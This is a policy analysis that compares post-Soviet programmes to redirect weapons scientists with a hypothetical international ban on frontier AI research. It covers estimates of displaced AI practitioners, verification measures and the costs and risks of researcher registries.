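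The science centers' agreements gave no one the right to ask what scientists did outside their projects or after the projects ended. Scientists could legally continue weapons research for their own institutes, and the institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of each inspection visit. The State Department replied that tracking people when they were not working for the centers would be impractical, and that it stayed in touch with many past participants. The practical objection is fair, but without such tracking the department could not have known whether a grantee who spent four months of the year on a project spent the other eight advising a foreign buyer.

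The selection process offered a way to test whether the grants worked. Before the Moscow board met in March 2001, State Department reviewers found that 92 of 148 proposals met their criteria, but they had money for only 31. The center could have used the teams behind the other 61 as a rough comparison group by checking where members of the funded and unfunded teams were working five years later. The comparison would have been imperfect because officials picked the strongest proposals, but sponsors would have learned more from it than from any count of participants.

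### People the programme was not meant for

The US Energy Department's programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, had more trouble limiting payments to its target group. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the payment records of 97 projects and found that 54% of the 6,453 participants had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. These people received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. On a $1 million project to build a particle accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had claimed no weapons background.

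The department's rules required that at least 60% of the people on each project have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement, partly because the lists of participants changed after approval. A project to find new biologically active compounds began with 27 proposed participants and ended up paying 152. Officials at the American laboratories that ran the projects disagreed about what percentage was required, and one had not heard of the rule. Some told GAO that Russian law prohibited them from asking participants about their backgrounds.

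GAO did not choose the projects at random and used only those with complete payment records, so the 54% figure may not be accurate for the whole programme. But the department's count of more than 16,770 scientists engaged included people without weapons experience, as its officials admitted. Its claim to have created 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs was also poorly supported. At one Russian institute the department had counted 350 jobs, but officials there could account for only 160, most of them part-time.

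About 15% of the participants, or 972 people, were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. The programme was intended to give old weapons scientists another career, but officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes that GAO interviewed said it also helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West.

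Officials at Lawrence Livermore defended the inclusion of younger people, arguing that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. This argument has some force, because a young physicist who learned from a bomb designer could also become a risk, but it would also justify paying the institutes' staff forever. By 2007 a senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency had told GAO that the programme was no longer relevant, since the economy was strong and Russian scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay regular salaries and find other funding, but the Energy Department was still supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered to have graduated. The Energy Department accepted most of GAO's recommendations but refused to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying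 it had already done so. GAO replied that those internal reviews, from 2004 and 2006, had looked at a wider set of programmes and were out of date.

### Whether the money kept weapons institutes alive

Critics in Congress had raised a broader objection since the mid-1990s, that the funding could create moral hazard by giving Russia less reason to cut costs that others were helping to cover. Russia had inherited more weapons institutes than it could afford. If foreign governments paid part of the staff's income, Moscow could postpone closing or shrinking the institutes and spend the savings on new weapons.

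In 1995 GAO reported that ISTC grants usually did not cover all of a scientist's time and that most grantees still worked at institutes engaged in weapons work, so some may still have been doing weapons research. Newspapers that had seen a draft of the report suggested that American money was supporting Russian weapons. The center's officials denied this and said the center had never meant to stop all weapons scientists from working on weapons at home, only to offer them other work so they would be less likely to sell their knowledge abroad. The National Research Council's committee investigated the charge and found no evidence that ISTC money had paid for military work.

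The Energy Department's programme fared worse. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Report Criticises Programme to Help Russian Scientists* (1999), GAO found that 51% of the money allocated up to June 1998 had never left the department. The Jamestown Foundation reported that GAO also thought the programme might have paid people still working on Russian nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and institutes that had given expertise to third countries. In *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists*, a hostile account of the same audit, Waller (1999) stated as fact that the programme "actually has paid the salaries" of people modernising Russia's nuclear weapons. Congress then prohibited the department from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them. It also barred payments to institutes or scientists found to have had contacts about weapons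 with a country of proliferation concern.

A ban on paying for weapons work does not fully answer the objection, because a grant that pays for half of a physicist's year frees half a salary in the institute's own budget for any other use. In 2008 the question was whether this freed money had helped Iran. Some institutes in the Energy Department's programme also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power station that Russia was building there, at Bushehr. At a hearing that February, described in Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman said that the programme was not enhancing Iran's nuclear programme and that scientists were paid only for work they delivered. When the committee chairman asked whether any of the money went to the institutes' overheads, Bodman did not know.

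The subsidy probably mattered more at some institutes than at others. In the mid-1990s the ISTC supplied between 10% and 50% of the budget at some of the institutes that the National Research Council's committee visited, but less than 2% at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research institute in Moscow. At the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, the center supported some 1,200 scientists for about half their time. Russia would probably have kept Sarov open without the grants because the institute designed its warheads, so the grants there may only have reduced what the government spent. A smaller institute that got a third of its income from abroad may have survived only because of the grants. But if it had closed, its staff would have lost their jobs all at once, which is what the sponsors were trying to avoid.

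American officials knew about this trade-off. When the State Department reviewed proposals, it weighed the risk that a project would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back its research. It also rejected projects with obvious military uses, such as a rocket to launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could deliver several warheads. It still approved hundreds of projects at weapons institutes because the weapons scientists worked there.

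In Lincoln Daily News (2011), a critic said that whatever good the programme had done, it "probably undid by supporting these institutes, which are weapons institutes". The defenders' most direct reply was that Russia's own arsenal was not the danger that worried them. One said that Russia's military institutes were a small threat compared with the programmes of Iran and North Korea, and that Russia and the United States were "not on the verge of war". This reply was reasonable in 2011 but has looked much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The verdict on the programme therefore depends heavily on a judgement about the host government, which can change after the money has been spent.

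### Known and alleged transfers

The cases that have become public provide the only direct evidence on whether weapons programmes received help. Some date from the worst years, before the centers opened. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, in May 1993, and reportedly got no response. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts his story and reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation had emigrated and that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Domaradskij's account shows that poverty alone could tempt a senior scientist, and that willing sellers did not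 always find buyers, which may partly explain why so few sales are known. His old institute later received ISTC grants.

Late in 1992 Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were about to leave for North Korea. The specialists came from the Makeyev design bureau in the Urals, which had designed missiles for Soviet submarines. The case shows that North Korea was recruiting and that a whole group of engineers had accepted. It supports the argument for acting quickly and limiting travel, but it isn't evidence of whether grants work, because the science center was still more than a year from opening. Some analysts believe that Makeyev's knowledge reached North Korea by other routes, because a later North Korean missile, the Musudan, closely resembles one of the bureau's designs.

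The best-known alleged transfer took place while the centers were operating. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, which a nuclear weapon needs to compress its core. The expert had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme and had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Journalists and independent analysts identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for decades at the Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70. Danilenko denied helping to build a bomb and said his work was on using explosions to make tiny industrial diamonds.

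If the allegation is true, one experienced man was enough to do serious harm two years after the ISTC opened, as the National Research Council's committee had feared. The case would show only that the programme had not stopped this scientist, not that grants fail to influence the people who receive them. The diamonds are also a problem for redirection itself, because they are a genuine civilian product that relies on the same skill in controlling explosions, and a science center could well have approved a project to make them.

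Expertise could also leak without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that brain drain increasingly took the form of training foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, citing national security. By then Iran was also trying harder to get expertise from the former Soviet biological institutes, according to officials quoted in GAO's *Biological Weapons*. Grants to individual scientists do little to prevent such training, because the university earns the fees and the lecturer may regard the course as ordinary teaching.

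The last case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a transfer happened at all. In December 2007 a Moscow court convicted Igor Reshetin, the head of TsNIIMash-Export, and several colleagues of illegally passing rocket technology to China. Reshetin was sentenced to more than eleven years. Prosecutors claimed the technology could be used in missiles, while the defendants and their supporters among Russian scientists insisted the information was already public. Russian security services had brought other contested cases against scientists with foreign contracts, so the conviction is not strong evidence that the company passed secrets to China. If it did, it was an established company working under a commercial contract, and extra income for individual scientists would probably not have stopped the transfer.

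## Which AI practitioners a ban would displace

Estimates of how many people an AI ban would affect range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions because they count different groups. Roughly hundreds of thousands of people publish AI research or produce AI inventions. A ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would probably displace about a tenth as many, because most AI authors seem to work on subjects that the draft would not restrict.

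### Estimates from 150 people to tens of millions

Scher and colleagues give a series of headcounts in their notes on Article IX.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to lead the training of a frontier model | under 150 | A remark by David Luan |
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | Common belief in the field, with Luan's remark as support |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | about 5,000 | Author lists for six models, with an allowance for other companies |
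| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | No source |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | about 1 million | Total staff of ten companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | millions or tens of millions | Users of AI websites and courses |

The groups are only roughly nested. A factory worker at a chip company may know nothing about AI, and a core researcher may not have attended a conference for years.

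The smallest figure refers to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Luan led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and was running an AI lab at Amazon by August 2025. That month, the journalist Alex Heath asked him how many people could plan and carry out the training of a frontier model (*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*). Luan guessed that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. He added about 500 others who would be extremely valuable on a team with enough of those 150 in it. The combined total of about 650 fits the "hundreds" in the table better than the 150 that Scher and colleagues quote.

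Luan was guessing, and he was competing to hire these people. He cited their scarcity to explain why it was rational for companies to pay them so much. But he also gave a reason why the group stays small. Engineers can divide ordinary software into parts and work on them separately, but every decision in training a model affects all the others, so people on a large team interfere with each other's work. If he is right, the number of experienced leaders depends partly on how many big projects exist, and a government could produce more leaders by starting a new one.

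New people can also join the group quickly. Luan told Heath that some of the best researchers had entered the field only three or four years earlier. In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco focused on long-term research bets*, Luan advertised for "a few dozen" recruits and invited physicists, mathematicians and people from quantitative finance to apply, whatever their experience. But he thought newcomers needed a few colleagues who had learned from earlier training runs. A foreign programme would therefore gain a great deal from hiring even one or two core researchers, who could teach the rest.

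The estimate of 5,000 is better documented. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people credited on six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They nearly doubled that total because Anthropic and xAI do not give enough detail to count their contributors, and other companies may also have capable staff.

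The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by the Stanford institute HAI, allows a rough check. It lists 95 notable models from 2025, 52 of them made by the same six companies. If the other developers had as many staff per model, the total would be about 4,900. The close match is partly luck, since Google credited about 95 people for each of its 12 models and Alibaba only 16 for each of its 11. The credits also omit anyone hired since, and may include people who helped only briefly. The true number could easily be twice as high, but it is unlikely to be 50,000.

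Conference attendance is a weaker measure because someone who goes to three conferences counts three times. Stanford HAI gives a total of 101,120 for 2025, well above the 70,000 in the draft's notes. Part of the difference may be that Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) covers thirteen conferences, while the newer series covers at least sixteen. Both publishers warn that online attendance is hard to measure. About 15,000 of the 2025 visits were to two robotics conferences and 17,000 to two computer vision conferences, and much of the work in those fields would stay legal.

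The figure of a million hardware employees is the least useful for judging displacement. The ten companies have 896,000 staff, but more than half work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial chip researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies may be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because a small group could not build its own chip factory.

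The largest group includes the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken a well-known online course in machine learning. These people have some of the relevant skills, but hardly any of them do work that a ban would stop.

### Where "hundreds of thousands" falls

Stanford HAI also reports how many AI authors and inventors live in each of 21 countries, using data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their research, datasets and models. The United States has 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520, and the 21 countries together have about 523,000. The data exclude China, which produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 7.3% for the United States. The world total is therefore probably much higher, although the country of origin is unknown for 39% of publications.

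Half a million people is a realistic size for the AI research community outside China, but much of its work would fall outside a ban. Healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision and software engineering are among the most common specialisms. Of about 264,000 AI publications in 2024, some 34,000 dealt with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. If authors were spread across subjects in the same way as papers, about 68,000 of the 523,000 would work on generative AI. That estimate would include many people who apply or test existing models, whose work would remain legal, but it leaves out China and some research on training methods that isn't labelled generative.

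The result is close to Scher's estimate in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. He based this on headcounts he and his colleagues published the year before, so it doesn't independently confirm them. He also expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. Fewer people could then matter, and a state could continue restricted research with hardly any of them.

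### Displacement depends on the work

Job titles are a poor guide to who would lose their work. One machine learning engineer may be improving how a general-purpose model learns, while another connects a finished model to a bank's customer records. A ban would stop only the first engineer's work. A physicist could be doing restricted research without "AI" in their title.

A better test is whether the ban would make a person's current work illegal on the day it took effect. By this test, the draft agreement would displace people doing prohibited research, but not those doing controlled research or working in neighbouring areas, however skilled they were.

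The number of people the authorities monitored would therefore differ from the number the ban displaced. Someone who left an AI company years before the ban would have no job there to lose, but Article IX would still allow officials to check their employment. Scher expects investment in the restricted areas to fall, so AI companies would probably dismiss sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. The sales staff and lawyers might need ordinary unemployment benefits, but a foreign AI programme would have no special reason to recruit them.

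### Hard cases

Engineers who run existing models for customers would probably keep their jobs. Scher expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could go on offering their current models after an agreement. But these engineers also look for ways to make models run faster. Article VIII restricts better training methods, and the commentary also counts advances in the algorithms used to run models, so the engineers might have to stop this part of their work.

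Specialists in medical imaging are less likely to be displaced, because the draft encourages their work. They would be affected only if they invented a method that also made general-purpose models much better. They would then have to report the method, after which they could resume their work.

A graduate student working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, is in a much harder position. The student needs very little equipment. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett, who studied the inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is within the sixteen chips the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

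A modest improvement would probably be lawful under the article, but the student could break the law if the improvement turned out to be large. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so nobody may know how good the optimiser is until someone has tested it at scale. The commentary's wider prohibition would remove this uncertainty, but the student would have to change thesis topics.

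Chip compiler engineers write the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. The draft restricts the design of faster chips but does not mention compilers. A better compiler does not change the number of operations in a training run, but it lets the same chips finish sooner. If it raised sixteen H100 chips from half to three-quarters of full speed, a run at the upper threshold would take about sixteen months instead of two years. That would help anyone secretly training a model on a small cluster. Compiler engineers' work could also fall under the restrictions if it made training practical on consumer hardware, which the commentary lists as a possible subject of future limits.

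The draft would let alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, continue some of their work. They could freely examine existing models and train them further, up to the draft's ceiling. They could not study how deception develops in a new model above the upper threshold.

A general exemption for alignment research would create a loophole, because some of that research makes models more capable. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies adopted it because it made their models more useful, and Luan told Heath that it was one of the changes in training methods that had moved the field forward. Officials would therefore have to judge alignment projects one at a time.

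A ban would not displace a retired founder of an AI company, who has no job to lose, but the founder may still be among the people a foreign government would most like to hire. Lists of current employees would miss such people. Luan worked at OpenAI and Google, co-founded the start-up Adept and moved to Amazon, which he left in 2026, according to GeekWire.

Amateurs do not earn a living from AI work, so a ban could not put them out of a job, though it could make them offenders. The training limits would hardly affect an amateur with one graphics card. A single H100 would have to run continuously for nearly four months to reach the lower threshold, and a gaming card would take much longer. The research restrictions could still apply if the amateur worked out a much more efficient way to train general-purpose models and published it. Scher includes researchers with few resources among the people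 who might break a ban, but expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

### How the legal boundary changes the count

The table matches possible boundaries for a ban with the groups each would displace. The matches are approximate because no one has counted how many researchers do work that a ban would prohibit.

| What the ban prohibits | Whom it would displace | Rough number |
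|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs only | The people who lead them and their most valuable colleagues | 650 |
| All development of new models at leading companies | Technical staff | 5,000 |
| All research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Those staff, plus researchers at universities and smaller companies | tens of thousands |
| All AI research | AI authors and inventors | over 500,000, plus those in China |
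| All technical work with AI | Everyone with basic technical skills | millions or tens of millions |

The number grows about tenfold from each row to the next. The text of Article VIII probably falls between the second and third rows, because it covers researchers everywhere but only significant or dramatic improvements. The commentary belongs in the third row. Only a ban on all AI research would displace hundreds of thousands of researchers, and the draft does not propose one.

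Restrictions on hardware could displace many more people. Nvidia had 36,000 employees in 2025 and AMD had 26,000 in 2023, and designing better chips is the main business of both. If even a third of them were designers of new chips, the ban would displace about 20,000 people, several times the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Factories could keep making existing chips, so most production workers would keep their jobs. To displace fewer people, a government could drop the limits on chip design and rely on monitoring the chips, but hidden data centres would then become smaller and harder to find each year as chips improved.

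Most displaced practitioners would probably find other work without special help. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 50,000 people did this work before the ban, that would leave the equivalent of 500 to 5,000 working illegally. Penalties and other measures would need to reach the people who continued, but nobody could identify them in advance.

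### Comparison with the Soviet scientists

A ban on general-purpose AI research would displace tens of thousands of people, a group similar in size to the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists. The AI group has a much smaller core, and Luan expects the number of people who can do important work to grow. The Soviet group was fixed and aging, at least until the institutes began recruiting again.

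The Soviet scientists all came from one collapsed state, and most lived in Russia, so foreign sponsors could reach them through agreements with a few governments that wanted the money. AI talent is concentrated in two rival countries that are both still running their programmes. Of the 2,708 people credited on the six models, about 80% worked on models from American companies and 20% on models from Chinese ones. The Chinese share is probably higher, because Scher and colleagues left out ByteDance and several other Chinese developers. They also describe a company in one country employing someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, in which case three governments would have to enforce the ban.

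The employers also differ greatly. Soviet weapons scientists worked for state institutes, often for their whole careers. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models in 2025, and universities produced only one. AI researchers change employers often, sometimes as a group, as when Luan took most of Adept's technical team to Amazon. A government could not reach them by signing an agreement with a few institutes, as the ISTC did.

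Secrecy made the Soviet scientists hard to identify, and foreign sponsors relied on the scientists' own governments to vouch for them. Several AI companies publish the names of hundreds of contributors to their models, so a government could start a list of core researchers from public documents. Developers are less open about their methods, and released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. But universities still produce most published AI research, which anyone can read. Much of the knowledge that a hostile government would have needed from a Soviet weapons designer is public in the case of AI, although only a few hundred people have practical experience of running the largest training projects.

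## Registries of researchers

A registry can burden the people on it lightly or heavily, depending on four choices.

- Who must be listed: the rule may cover people by their past work, their present job, their training or their access to something dangerous.
- What they report: a change of employer is a small thing to disclose, while a research plan or a list of foreign contacts is much more.
- Who sees the list: it may stay with one domestic agency, or the police, intelligence services and foreign inspectors may read it too.
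- What follows from silence: a missed report may bring a reminder, a fine, an investigation or a prosecution.

If officials never follow up a missing report, the people who keep reporting will mostly be those with nothing to hide.

A registry resembles some other controls, but it can track people after they have left the work, as the employment monitoring in Article IX would track former AI researchers. A licence permits a kind of work, so a person who gives up the work can give up the licence. A security clearance records a government's judgement that it can trust someone with its secrets. A declaration of organisations lists companies and sites for inspectors to visit, and need not name anyone who works there.

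### Occupied Germany, 1946

The Allied Control Council, through which American, British, French and Soviet commanders jointly governed Germany after World War II, tried to register all of the country's researchers. Its Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), banned applied research on military subjects and on a schedule of other topics. Topics on a second schedule needed written permission. The law banned basic research only if it was mainly military or needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work.

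Only authorised establishments could do research. Every four months they had to send the commander of their occupation zone a technical report detailed enough for a competent person to verify the results. The report listed each problem studied, its source of funding and the person in charge. Once a year they also had to describe their work in language "as non-technical as possible".

Article VI of the law extended control to individuals by requiring all research and technical staff, whatever their subject, to be on a register held by the zone commander. The Control Council also ruled that past weapons work was not in itself a reason to dismiss or punish anyone, which gave scientists less reason to hide their wartime jobs. But it also used Article VI to order the removal of senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis.

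A violation could bring up to five years in prison or up to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases death or hard labour for life. The Control Council made the heads of establishments responsible for compliance. According to Archivportal-D's catalogue entry *Mitteilung der Entlassung von Professor Dr. Robert Havemann*, Havemann was dismissed as administrative director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry for refusing to work with the research control office and failing to meet his duties under the law.

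The later history of the files matters for any future registry. The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) is a formerly secret index to reports that establishments in the American zone filed between 1946 and 1948. The reports included staff registers and a sheet of personal details on each individual, and anyone with the right access could borrow a complete set from the CIA's library. Most of the Berlin entries in the index have no obvious connection with weapons. One laboratory made fingernail preparations, another studied papyrus as a source of cellulose, and a fisheries institute investigated rigor mortis in fish. The index gives the researchers' names and their laboratories' street addresses, and the CIA has since released it to the public.

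Law No. 25 caught so many harmless people because it listed them by occupation. An AI ban that registered everyone with machine learning skills would catch far more, without four occupying armies to enforce it. The surviving records also do not show whether registering people prevented any military research, because the Allies were inspecting laboratories and destroying military equipment at the same time.

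### People who handle dangerous pathogens

American rules on pathogens list people by what they can access. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that hold organisms such as anthrax and toxins such as ricin. Nobody may have access to these materials without government approval, and eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines access to include the ability to gain possession. Approval lasts at most three years. When a laboratory ends someone's access, it must immediately tell the government and give the reason.

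Applicants fill in a form and send fingerprints, which takes about an hour and a half and costs them $22. According to the FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024), staff then search criminal, immigration and other federal databases, and they keep the fingerprints so that a later arrest or conviction triggers an alert. The FBI promises to use the information for no other purpose. Each check costs the government about $266.

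At the end of 2024 the programme had 8,902 approved people at 230 registered organisations. It granted 4,210 approvals that year and refused 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one was refused on mental health grounds. Four people appealed and none succeeded, which is not very alarming because most of these grounds are matters of record. Appeals would matter much more if officials had to decide whether someone's research was too close to a restricted topic.

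The rules allow refusal for suspected terrorism or work for a foreign power, but none of the 18 refusals was for either reason. A scientist with a clean record who intended to sell what he knew would probably pass. The check keeps some people away from dangerous material, and breaking the rules is a crime. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of five years in prison for knowingly transferring certain agricultural pathogens to an unregistered person.

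This system is closer to licensing than to a registry of experts. A microbiologist who knows how to grow anthrax but has no access to a sample does not need approval, and the rules do not require people to report anything after their access ends. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to check everyone with access to a large monitored computing cluster. A government could do this cheaply. At the FBI's price, checking 5,000 people would cost about $1.3 million and checking 100,000 about $27 million, or $9 million a year if it repeated the checks every three years. But the list would leave out the people the ban had put out of work, because they would no longer have access to the clusters.

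### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare facilities and activities, and its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* provides for inspectors to visit the sites and verify the declarations. In Britain, the energy ministry, DESNZ, handles annual declarations for plants that work with certain chemicals.

Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention involves individual chemists only during inspections, when inspectors have the right to interview a facility's staff, as Scher notes in his 2026 paper on verifying research limits. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, but no state has yet requested one.

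The chemical approach burdens individuals least, and it is possible because chemical plants are large enough to find. AI research can be much less conspicuous, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the small clusters researchers could use. The best argument for registering people is that if inspectors cannot find the equipment, the researchers may be the only part of a secret project they have any chance of tracing.

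### Scher's 28 measures

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. Eight would help find covert projects, twelve would monitor declared organisations, and five would check how known AI chips are used. The last three would stop dangerous models, data and methods from spreading.

The measures for declared organisations assume that high-risk organisations and individuals would declare themselves to inspectors and accept monitoring. High-risk here means that their lawful work is close to restricted research, or that they have the expertise and resources to do such research. These declarations would amount to a small registry, and several measures would apply directly to the people on it. The proposal does not specify what would happen to someone who failed to declare.

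| Measure | What the researcher would have to do | Precedent Scher cites |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Answer questions about work since the ban | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Monitoring software | Accept tracking on work devices | Companies and classified workplaces |
| Review of plans | Submit a research plan in advance | Ethics boards for research on people |
| Review of results | Submit findings before publication | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 |
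| Attestation | Sign, with colleagues from other divisions, that no restricted research is under way | Executives' certification of company accounts |
| Controlled workplace | Work in a secured room without personal devices | Facilities for classified information |
| Lie detection | Take a test during interviews | CIA and NSA staff screening |

Scher thinks interviews, attestations, whistleblower channels and ordinary intelligence gathering would be easy to adopt, and he expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective at finding covert projects. Whistleblowing does not require a registry, because informants come forward themselves. His model for it is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

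The catalogue has no entry for a universal registry, an employment programme or travel limits. The omission is only weak evidence that Scher opposes them, because he did not name the approaches he left out as least promising. His subject was verification, and paying people to do other work is not a form of verification. Still, he included preventive measures such as protecting companies' secrets, so redirection would have fitted.

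An earlier paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), went further on tracking people. Among the capacities that a halt might require, it listed tracking key researchers, possibly including their location and affiliation, to make sure that they had not joined a secret project. It rated this capacity highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdle stood in the way, but the rating did not cover whether tracking would be lawful or politically acceptable. The draft agreement of November 2025 left out location, and the 2026 catalogue has no separate entry for tracking people, although its intelligence measures could include it.

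A registry's value depends on who is breaking the ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and an academic or other researcher with few resources. Inspectors can find the companies without a list of their staff, and the lone researcher might never have qualified for the list. A government running a secret project would control its own registry and could invent civilian jobs for the people involved. Foreign inspectors could catch this only by meeting people on the list. If thirty specialists in large training runs were never available for an interview, inspectors would have a reason to look further. Interviews would stop working if AI systems took over the research, which Scher thinks is possible.

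### How many innocent people a check would flag

Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 people on a country's registry are secretly doing prohibited research. Suppose also that officials check everyone on the registry, for example by interviewing them or searching for unexplained income, and that the check catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent.

The check flags 90 of the 100 violators and 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900 people. Of the 5,085 people flagged, fewer than 2 in 100 are violators, because the share of violators on the list, called the base rate, is so small. If *p* is the base rate, *s* is the proportion of violators the check catches and *f* is the proportion of innocent people it flags, then the share of flagged people who are violators is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

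A registry of 5,000 people does better, but only if the violators are on it.

| People listed | Violators on the list | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Violators among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 90 | 245 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 45 | about 248 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 250 | 1.8% |

The last row shows what happens if officials choose the 5,000 at random. They bother far fewer innocent people, but a flagged person is no more likely to be a violator than before, and 95 violators are not on the list. The gain comes from knowing in advance who is likely to break the ban, which for AI probably means people with experience in frontier training.

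Officials could also run a second check on the people flagged by the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 violators and about 250 innocent people would still be flagged, much the same as with the best list of 5,000. In practice the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, a researcher whose lawful work resembles restricted research would look suspicious to both a code reviewer and an interviewer.

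Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks that even a weak signal can be useful if it only prompts further investigation. The state could manage the extra work. If each flagged person took an investigator one day, the list of 100,000 would need about 23 full-time investigators for a year. The treatment of the 4,995 innocent people while they are investigated matters more. A quiet second look would do them little harm, but if a flag suspends someone's job or passport, the registry punishes about 55 innocent people for each violator it finds.

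Even a simple check for who has failed to report would run into this problem. If 5% of honest people forget the deadline, they will be the vast majority of those who miss it. Prosecuting everyone who misses a report, as Law No. 25 allowed, would therefore be a poor rule for an AI registry.

### Objections to keeping a list

A registry would list the people a hostile government would most like to find. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, so people with dangerous knowledge can be targets as well as suspects. A foreign recruiter would use the same list to look for people who had recently lost their jobs.

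The names are already available. AI companies credit their staff publicly, and the Iranian killings show that a determined attacker can identify people even in a secretive programme. But an up-to-date registry would also record who had left, where they had gone and whether they had found work. The interviews in the draft agreement would also officially introduce the American and Chinese governments to each other's specialists. Oversight by the home country would make an open job offer difficult, but the interviewers would still learn whom to approach later. A safer design would keep the names with the home country and let foreign inspectors draw a small random sample to interview, though the home country could leave people off the list before the draw.

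Repression is harder to prevent through a registry's design, because the government that runs the registry may misuse it. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his measures for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or excessive surveillance. AI researchers include prominent critics of governments and companies, and an official who wanted to harass one could demand an interview or reclassify their subject. The CIA's German files show how easily other agencies can acquire records collected for arms control, even when those agencies mean no harm to the people listed. The FBI's promise to use pathogen applications for a single purpose is a better model, but a later government could change the rule and keep the data.

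Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. They argue that targeted oversight now could avoid the much more invasive measures that would be needed to regulate dangerous AI after its release. This will persuade anyone who thinks such AI is near, but it does not justify a long registry over a short one. It also supports controls on chips at least as well as controls on people, since chips can be counted without asking people where they work.

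A registry might also deter people from lawful work. The pathogen programme offers little evidence either way. The number of registered laboratories rose by four in 2024, but nobody knows how many young scientists chose another subject to avoid the paperwork. That paperwork is light, and researchers' duties end when their access does. A registry based on past work would be more of a deterrent, because a single thesis could keep a student on it for decades. Students would have most reason to avoid subjects just outside the ban, including the alignment research that the ban's supporters want to continue.

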